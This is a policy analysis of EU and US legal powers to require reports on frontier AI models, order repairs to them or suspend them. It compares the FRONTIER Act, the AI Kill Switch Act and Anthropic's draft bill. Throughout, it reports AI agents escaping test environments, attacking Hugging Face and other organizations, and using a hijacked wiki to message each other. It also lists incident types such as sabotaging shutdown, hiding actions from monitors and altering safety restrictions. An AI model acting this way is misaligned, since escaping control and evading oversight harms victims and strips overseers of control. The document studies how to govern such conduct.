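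Another difficulty is that the Act mostly covers models on the European market. The main attacker in the Hugging Face incident was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The attack also involved agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, during the incident. The institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. On a narrow reading, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the same attack if only the internal model had carried it out. That would be a strange result, because internal models often have fewer safeguards than released ones.

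OpenAI has also filed a report about agents that took over a German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy, given that the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. OpenAI may have filed it partly as a courtesy. Similarly, the Institute for Law & AI considers it far from clear that any of the three American state reporting laws would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

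The institute proposes that the AI Office revise its guidelines to explicitly cover attacks by a model and near misses that reveal a greater risk. It would also like the reporting duty to cover unreleased models that have a substantial effect in Europe, though it is unsure whether the current Act allows this. It also suggests a safe harbour from penalties for companies that report incidents, as in aviation and in Australia's plans.

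A safe harbour would probably produce more reports, but it should not excuse a developer from fixing what it reports. Otherwise a company could disclose the water-utility flaw promptly, leave it unfixed for six weeks and avoid a fine. A safe harbour also does nothing about incidents that developers miss. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The institute has recommended that California require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and Europe would benefit from the same rule.

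### The first requests and a possible investigation

The AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

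OpenAI and Anthropic became the main targets. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models broke into three organizations during security tests, because supposedly isolated test environments had been left connected to the internet. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent requests under the Act. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said that the Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press.

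As of 4 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company. Its powers had taken effect four months earlier, and the companies had disclosed the break-ins at about the same time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that day that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

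An investigation would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Omnibus left this exemption in place. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which does not describe an escape very well. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether the Act needs an update to cover models still in testing.

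The Commission may be able to act despite the exemption. Bloomberg's sources say it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. Developers must in any case assess systemic risks for models already on sale or on their way to the European market, so this argument looks stronger for those models than for an internal model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

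The Office will also need enough people who can judge a developer's answers. It does not appear to have published a current number of enforcement staff. In 2025 the Commission said the whole Office had more than 125 people, including those working on research funding and industrial policy. The Omnibus now requires the Office to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget process. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asked outside experts for advice on how to evaluate systemic-risk models. The Office can also appoint such experts to run tests, which would help if they were available at short notice.

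Politics may limit the Office as much as staffing does. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the dispute. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the first year of enforcement to bring more corrective orders than large fines. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine would. But such an order would also hurt European customers, so a developer with many of them may not expect the Commission to recall its model.

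## The FRONTIER Act: auditors first, the Commerce Department last

The EU's AI Office can act against a risk that is serious but not yet urgent. The main American bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), leaves such risks to private assessors and lets the Commerce Department suspend a model only when a catastrophe is imminent. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four other House members. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal yet.

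The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft also covered research, schools and workforce training, so as a single bill it might have gone to eight committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). It was split up instead. Most of the package went into eleven bills that cleared the House science committee in July, while the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act and went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records only the bill's introduction and referral, and no vote appears to have followed.

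As Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC*, the draft relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over a model's release. The bill adds emergency orders. It also drops the draft's whistleblower protections and $100 million a year for CAISI, both of which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had noted. The only new money the bill provides for this work is a registration fee that covers the cost of registering developers.

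### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assigns companies duties by tier, based on their computing power, revenue and spending on AI development. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
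| Large | also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
| Very large | also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | hire a licensed assessor for continuing assessment |

An auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. An assessor, which is a licensed IVO, judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Only very large developers need an assessor.

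Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, defends the tiers as a way to regulate a handful of companies without burdening start-ups (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Neither the reporting duties nor the emergency orders would cover an equally dangerous model trained with less computing power.

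Assessments would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor, so the duty would never start if Commerce never licensed anyone. The assessor would have up to six months to report. Even if Commerce issued a licence on the day its rules were due, the first report might come two years after the bill became law.

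### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The assessor mainly judges whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each.

An incident would count only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or did more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to contribute in one of three ways: by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

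The test compares total benefits with total expected losses, which makes it weak for a useful model. Suppose a model produces $30 billion of benefits a year and has a flaw that creates a 2% chance each year of a $5 billion attack. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the model passes easily. But a $40 million repair that prevented most of that loss would be worth making. A better test would be whether each additional safeguard costs less than the harm it prevents.

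Assessors could make up for some of this. Nobody can estimate a 2% chance of catastrophe with much confidence, so a careful assessor would want a wide margin. The Under Secretary can also license an assessor only if the methods it submits are adequate. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of IVOs, likes the combination of one public standard and competing methods. But the bill leaves open whose benefits count and how to compare them with deaths, so two honest assessors could disagree about the same model.

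### A deficiency, day by day

Suppose an assessor finds the water-utility flaw from earlier sections in a very large developer's model and decides that it leaves too much catastrophic risk. The bill then sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The assessor sends its report and recommended repairs to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| Day 14 | The developer tells the assessor what it has done or intends to do |
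| Day 21 | The assessor gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| Day 30 | The developer sends the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report |

The first report goes to the developer and officials at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the findings before officials see them. The Under Secretary receives the opinion from the developer, nine days after the assessor signs it if everyone uses the full time allowed.

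A shorter timetable applies to problems that come up between regular reports. If an assessor decides that an earlier clean finding no longer holds, it has seven days to file a supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to respond, the assessor has another seven to give an opinion, and Commerce must have both by day 21. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

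An assessor loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a strong reason to record problems and should discourage leniency, though it may also produce long lists of minor recommendations. Developers still choose their own assessors, and the bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to Commerce. It also provides no temporary replacement for an assessor that loses its licence.

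### When the danger is serious but not imminent

By day 30, the assessor may have called the developer's plan inadequate, and Commerce may have received the opinion. But the bill does not clearly require the developer to make the repair.

Section 5 allows penalties of up to $1 million a day against a developer that does not hire an assessor, denies the assessor access, misses a report or misleads Commerce about its plans. It does not penalize a developer for ignoring a recommended repair. The developer must say what it intends to do, but it could truthfully answer that it will wait until after its next product launch. If it promises a repair and then drops it, the assessor must file a supplemental report, which starts another exchange of letters.

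Under section 5, a developer that left the flaw open for six months but filed everything on time would therefore owe nothing, while one that fixed it immediately but described the repair ten days late could owe $10 million.

Several other provisions come close to requiring a repair, but none does. The Under Secretary can order an assessment of whether the developer has carried out a recommendation, but this only produces information. One sentence refers to "corrective action obligations under this section", which suggests that the drafters thought they had created some, but the section contains no duty to repair. Commerce must also write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but that instruction is in a list of rules for licensing assessors, so it most naturally concerns the assessors' own failings. Even if the rules also covered developers, the penalties in section 5 would not apply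 to developers who broke them.

The safety frameworks offer a more promising route. Section 4 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and a court can order them to do so and fine them up to $1 million a day. If leaving the flaw unfixed breaks a promise in the framework, the government can enforce that promise. The Under Secretary also sets minimum requirements for frameworks, and could try to require a promise to carry out an assessor's recommendations by a deadline.

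A rule like that would fill most of the gap if it survived a legal challenge. Developers could argue that Congress had authorized minimum standards for a planning document, not a general power to order repairs. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives that argument some support by calling the rulemaking authority "narrow". An Under Secretary who did not want the power could also decline to write the rule.

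Commerce might instead try to interpret its emergency power broadly, but I expect a court would require a more immediate risk. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a large enough disaster. Read literally, these definitions make a flaw that attackers might exploit next year a present risk today. But that reading would make the word "imminent" redundant, and elsewhere the bill treats imminent risks as a special group that assessors must refer quickly.

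The developer would still have some reasons to act. The public could read the redacted report, and if an attack later killed people, their families' lawyers could use the ignored recommendation as evidence of negligence. Unlike Ball's plan for private governance, the bill gives developers no protection from such lawsuits. But a lawsuit filed after an attack would come too late to get the flaw fixed before that attack.

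One argument for leaving this gap is that an official who could order every repair an assessor recommended would have a lot of control over how companies build models. The White House had also asked Congress in March not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Congress could limit the power to cases with a written finding of serious risk, and include a deadline and quick access to a judge. It could also let the developer choose a different repair if the assessor agreed that it worked equally well. Without such a power, Commerce has to wait until the danger is bad enough to justify a suspension.

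Fathom, which otherwise supports the bill, asked for tools to make companies close gaps "early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Trahan moved in that direction on 19 November, when she outlined a revision that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). As of late November she had not published the full text, so it is unclear how long developers would have to comply or what they could challenge in court.

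### Emergency orders

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary has no deadline for responding and can decide to do nothing. The power covers every frontier developer, but smaller ones have no licensed assessor to make a referral. Commerce would have to learn of the danger from incident reports or some other source.

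The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before the order takes effect, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to be heard and an opportunity to fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so the Secretary might argue that the 90 minutes Anthropic had in June would be enough. If the danger is too imminent to give notice, the Secretary can act at once but must explain why in writing and promptly give the developer an opportunity to fix the problem afterwards.

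The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the danger and the restrictions, set a timetable for compliance, state what would end the order and describe any repair that could remove the imminent danger. It can cover one feature, one group of users or only versions without a specified safeguard. For example, the Secretary could stop the model from answering questions about water-treatment controls until it had a better filter, which Lutnick had no power to do under export law in June.

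An order also covers development and internal use, so it can apply to models the public never sees. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it extends to modified versions of the model and to new models that anyone bound by the order trains largely on the original model's outputs. Without this extension, a developer could avoid the order by renaming a slightly altered copy.

The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days from receiving it to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold one and decide. The developer gets all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. That is much better than the verbal evidence Anthropic says it received, but the hearing is run by the Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses.

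Applying early can shorten the provisional order. If the developer applies on day 1 and gets an answer on day 31, the order ends on day 38 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. If the developer applies on day 10 and gets an answer on day 40, the order can run to day 45. If the Secretary never decides the application, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, and can issue another provisional order only if the facts are materially different.

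A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on current facts. A developer could be offline for about 135 days before the first renewal. If Commerce has published methods for judging the danger, the Secretary must apply them and include the results in the finding. The bill doesn't require Commerce to publish any methods, so Commerce could avoid this check by publishing none.

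The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the order's stated conditions or the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. That is a long wait for a company that fixes the flaw in a few days, but the Secretary can answer sooner.

Violating an order can bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not be enough to make it comply. The Attorney General can also get a court order requiring compliance, and anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order faces up to 10 years in prison.

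Congress receives each order within three days. Commerce has to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might not get an official explanation of why a model was unavailable for six weeks.

### Getting before a judge

No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the provisional order expires or the Secretary lifts it, the developer may never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. Anthropic's 18-day halt would have fallen entirely within the provisional period.

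The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether the exception covers a challenge to one order, such as a claim that a valid law was used to silence a particular company. A developer also could not refuse an order and put its case to a judge before paying any penalty, as General Electric could with a Superfund order.

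Developers can challenge final orders only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges usually defer to the agency's technical judgments if the agency has explained them properly.

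Keeping courts out at first prevents a judge from putting a dangerous model back online before anyone understands the problem, but this argument is weaker by the sixth week than in the first. A developer that wins only after 45 days may already have lost much of a new model's most profitable period. The bill could allow a quick court review after 10 days and keep the order in force during the review.

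### Section 8 as the only route

The bill is meant to prevent another improvised halt. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action taken outside that section would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

The clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for acting, so whether it would have stopped Lutnick's letter in June depends on what counts as the reason for the letter. A future Secretary could avoid the clause by citing national security, as Lutnick did, and saying that no catastrophe was imminent. Commerce would then have to follow the careful procedure for the gravest dangers but could still use export controls for lesser ones.

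The June halt would have been hard to justify under section 8. Lutnick would have needed evidence that a disaster on the scale the bill requires was possible, and Anthropic's tests of weaker models were evidence against that. The clause also covers actions that have the effect of limiting a model, so it might apply to informal pressure like the request to OpenAI. But a company that complied to stay on good terms with the White House would probably not sue.

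Putting one department in charge makes the process more predictable for developers, and Congress would know whom to question. But it could cause trouble during an attack by an escaped agent, when the FBI or the military might know more than Commerce. They could still help the victims and investigate the crime, but they would have to persuade the Commerce Secretary to restrict the developer's model because of the imminent danger.

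### State attorneys general as a second enforcer

State attorneys general can opt in to receive incident reports, assessments and referrals from assessors. They can then sue developers for breaching their duties under sections 4 and 5, seek the same $1 million daily penalties as the federal government, and ask a court to order compliance. This in effect makes them a backstop in case the Justice Department neglects the law or goes easy on a politically favoured company.

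A state must normally notify the federal Attorney General before it sues, and the Attorney General may join the case. If the Attorney General has already sued over a violation, no state can start a case against the same company over that violation until the federal case ends. If a state sued first, a later federal suit pauses the state's case on any violation both suits cover. The state can resume only if a court dismisses the federal claim without a binding decision on the merits.

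This protects a developer from paying twice or facing contradictory court orders, but it could also let a small federal settlement block a larger state penalty. Suppose California seeks $60 million for two months of missing reports, and the Justice Department files its own suit over the same reports and settles for $2 million. If the settlement counts as a binding resolution, California's case stays on hold. The bill could reduce this risk by letting states object to a federal settlement before a judge approves it.

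States have no part in emergency orders. They can enforce only the duties that the bill creates, so they cannot use sections 4 and 5 to enforce a recommended repair unless the developer's framework requires it.

### Protecting assessors from lawsuits

Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the assessor that checked the model. The bill makes licensed assessors immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. It takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines. A victim must prove the misconduct and its role in the injury by clear and convincing evidence, and cannot demand internal documents until the assessor has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

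Without some protection from liability, there might be no assessors. A firm that earns $20 million a year from a developer could not pay for a $5 billion disaster, and few insurers would want to cover that risk. Liability on that scale could also make assessors too cautious to approve anything.

But the immunity goes further than this argument requires. If an assessor knowingly approved a false report and the resulting attack did $2 billion in property damage without hurting anyone, the property owners could not sue the assessor. The bill forbids assessors from knowingly misrepresenting facts but sets no fine for doing so. The assessor could lose its licence, and lying to the government is a crime under other laws. A cap on damages, perhaps a few times the assessor's annual fees, would keep firms in the market while still putting some of their money at risk.

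### Overriding state laws

Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the clause targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, apply their general laws to developers and set rules for their own purchases.

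The word "new" may cause litigation, since a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. The bill also has no clause linking section 9 to its other provisions. If a court struck down the federal reporting duties as compelled speech, the ban on state reporting laws might survive, leaving no reporting rules at either level.

The parent draft would have overridden state rules on model development, including California's law on disclosing training data, for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill's ban is narrower but has no expiry date.

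Supporters want to avoid a different set of rules in every state, which Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, calls a "fifty-state patchwork". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate covers AI laws of all kinds and depends on the trade group's assumptions, so it is weak evidence of the savings from overriding state laws on three subjects that affect few companies.

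Critics objected to the draft's override of state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but thought the override made it harmful overall. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that a coalition from Trahan's state had asked her to reconsider the override.

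The narrower wording addresses some of these objections, especially those about child safety and civil rights. The remaining tradeoff is not obviously bad for safety, because the bill's daily penalties could far exceed the fines in the three state laws. But if the federal rule proved weak, states could not require faster reports or stricter audits.

A state law requiring developers to repair dangerous flaws might survive, because repair is not one of the three subjects. A developer would argue that it interferes with the federal system of assessors and emergency orders, and a court might agree. If the court disagreed, a state could create the power to require repairs that the Act lacks.

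### The November revision

Trahan's revision would replace the federal ceiling with a floor, so federal law would override only weaker state laws. Judges would often have to decide which law is stronger, for example when a state requires reports within 24 hours but sets much smaller fines. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

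The current bill will expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January, so Trahan or someone else will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who will join their House leadership, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

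These majorities make a floor more likely to pass the House but do not guarantee a law. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join Democrats. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and dislikes anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If he vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

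## Other American proposals for emergency power over AI models

OpenAI models that had broken out of an internal test attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had prompted them to find and exploit weaknesses to measure how well they could hack, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. No American law required OpenAI to be able to switch the models off.

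The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would change that. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security, instead of Commerce, halt a model, and only after something has gone wrong.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

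The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they offer to others, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. Homeland Security would update both definitions every year.

Within 90 days, the department would have to write rules requiring these companies to keep a working means of shutdown. A company would need to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. The department must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures:

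- slowing the model down or reducing its computing power
- disabling one capability
- suspending the model or shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version

With the milder measures, a developer could block questions about water-treatment controls while a hospital kept using the same model to summarize patients' notes. But the department only has to consider these measures, so the final rules might require little more than a way to shut a model down.

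The department could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
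- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires any harm, and its thresholds are far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the FRONTIER Act.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company carries it out, preserves the model's weights and activity records, warns users and confirms that it has complied. Officials then check this, inspecting the site if necessary, but they cannot operate the switch themselves. This is a weakness if a model has disabled the switch, because ordering the company to use it would achieve little. Regular drills would help, and the department could probably require them, but the bill does not mention them.

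An order takes effect without a hearing. The company has 48 hours after receiving it to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if there is no response by then, the request is denied. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. This gives it more recourse than it would have against a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, which a court generally cannot review. But the bill sets no expiry date and no condition for lifting an order, so a company that had fixed the problem would depend on the Secretary or the court to let it back online.

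A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for breaking the other rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would be ruinous. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue might still make more money by paying the fines than by obeying. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge's order would be much harder to ignore than a fine.

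### Waiting for an incident or acting on a forecast

The Hugging Face attack may not count as a covered incident. The definition excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing, and OpenAI described the attack as part of an internal evaluation. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. That seems the better reading, since otherwise the exception would protect many of the escapes the bill is meant to address. The published draft is dated 13 July, so Lieu probably did not write the exception with this attack in mind, and a revised bill could clarify this in one sentence.

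Waiting for an incident has an advantage over the FRONTIER Act's approach, which depends on a forecast. Investigators can usually tell from logs whether an agent broke into another company's servers, but a forecast is much easier to dispute. If halting a model would cost $200 million and prevent an attack that would do $5 billion in damage, the halt is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 4%, but nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 6% one. Officials who act on forecasts will sometimes halt models that would have done no harm, and every company whose model is halted will say that this happened to it. Waiting for proof avoids that dispute but does nothing to prevent the first attack.

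This matters less when the first incident is small. An agent that hides its actions from a monitor may not have hurt anybody, and a shutdown then could prevent something worse. It matters much more when people misuse a model, because a model that helps a criminal attack a water utility is doing what its user asked and hiding nothing. The first covered incident may then be the deaths of 10 people.

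The graduated measures are meant for cases where there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. But a company would only have to be able to take them, and the department could not order it to do so until an incident had occurred. Congress could fix this by letting the department order the milder measures on evidence of such a risk and allowing a full shutdown only after an incident.

The bill has not become law, and like the FRONTIER Act it will expire on 3 January. Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

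### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act would require a judge's approval before the government could halt an AI model. Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress, on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to halt a model, and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

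*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how much a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Government testers would in effect be expert witnesses. The developer could call its own engineers, who know the model better, and this would give it an advantage in a close case.

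Independent evaluators would examine each developer periodically and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to notify the Commerce Department of any imminent risk. They would register with the department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

The draft is narrower than the framework published in June by Anthropic (2026), which offered lawmakers several ways to block or deter unsafe models. An agency could act if a developer had not completed the required evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. None of these triggers requires the danger to be imminent. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on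 models already in use.

The framework also suggested two possible limits on the agency. The first would require it to go to court for any remedy, though in an emergency it could get a provisional remedy that would end unless a court upheld it within a set time. The second would let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Lawmakers could combine these options as they liked. Anthropic's October draft kept the court requirement and added a requirement of imminence for halting a model.

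### Critics of the draft and Anthropic's reply

The harshest critics thought the draft would make people less safe than no new law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected to the combination of two provisions. The federal government could halt a model only after meeting a very high standard, which included explaining in detail why nothing else would prevent the catastrophe, and states and their courts would lose the power to suspend a model to prevent a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces Calvin's statement and largely agrees with it.

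Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic's draft might prevent a state court from granting that request.

Calvin also complained that the judge must weigh the harm of halting a model but not the harm of leaving it running. This may matter less than it seems, because the judge must first find that a catastrophe is imminent, which is the harder requirement to meet.

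Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways, because it gives the government almost no power to write rules and makes an emergency shutdown harder. He conceded that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit those powers, since they are the easiest for a president to use against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has more reason than most companies to worry about that. Bullock preferred the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information, and he liked that evaluators would work with a developer continuously. But he thought that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding checks. Anthropic had itself warned of "evaluator shopping" in its June framework and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign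 the best ones at random.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made the opposite criticism of the draft. He argued that a lower threshold for frontier systems could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian news report. The June framework would cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. Few start-ups would be covered if the draft kept those limits.

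Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and that the draft took its thresholds from California law. He compared the procedure to urgent workplace-safety cases. Mowshowitz points out that under workplace-safety law, the Labor Secretary can ask a federal judge to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

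The comparison suggests that an emergency power can require a judge's order and still be fast. A judge can act within hours if the law allows a temporary order on incomplete evidence. The draft's main problem is that Commerce would have to prove too much in those hours. The draft could let a judge suspend a model for a few days on a credible report, and apply the stricter test only to a longer suspension.

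Cimino also said that the draft would leave export controls and other national-security powers in place. The draft would stop agencies other than Commerce from suspending a model, but Commerce itself used export controls against Anthropic in June. If Cimino is right, a Commerce Secretary who expected to lose in court could try export controls again.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cimino accepted that the override of state law was "not precise enough". He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Anthropic would also reconsider the risk thresholds and propose requirements for evaluators. He pointed out that the draft already let a court halt a model used only inside the company, and required a report when a model escaped and gained access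 to outside systems. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early private draft, and no revised version appears to have become public since.

### Orders that lapse after 72 hours

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August blueprint for legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let senior officials in offices named in the law act against a model before going to court. They could stop a model's development, internal use or release, order a specific repair, or recall a model already in use. Any such order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse after a fixed period if the court had not ruled.

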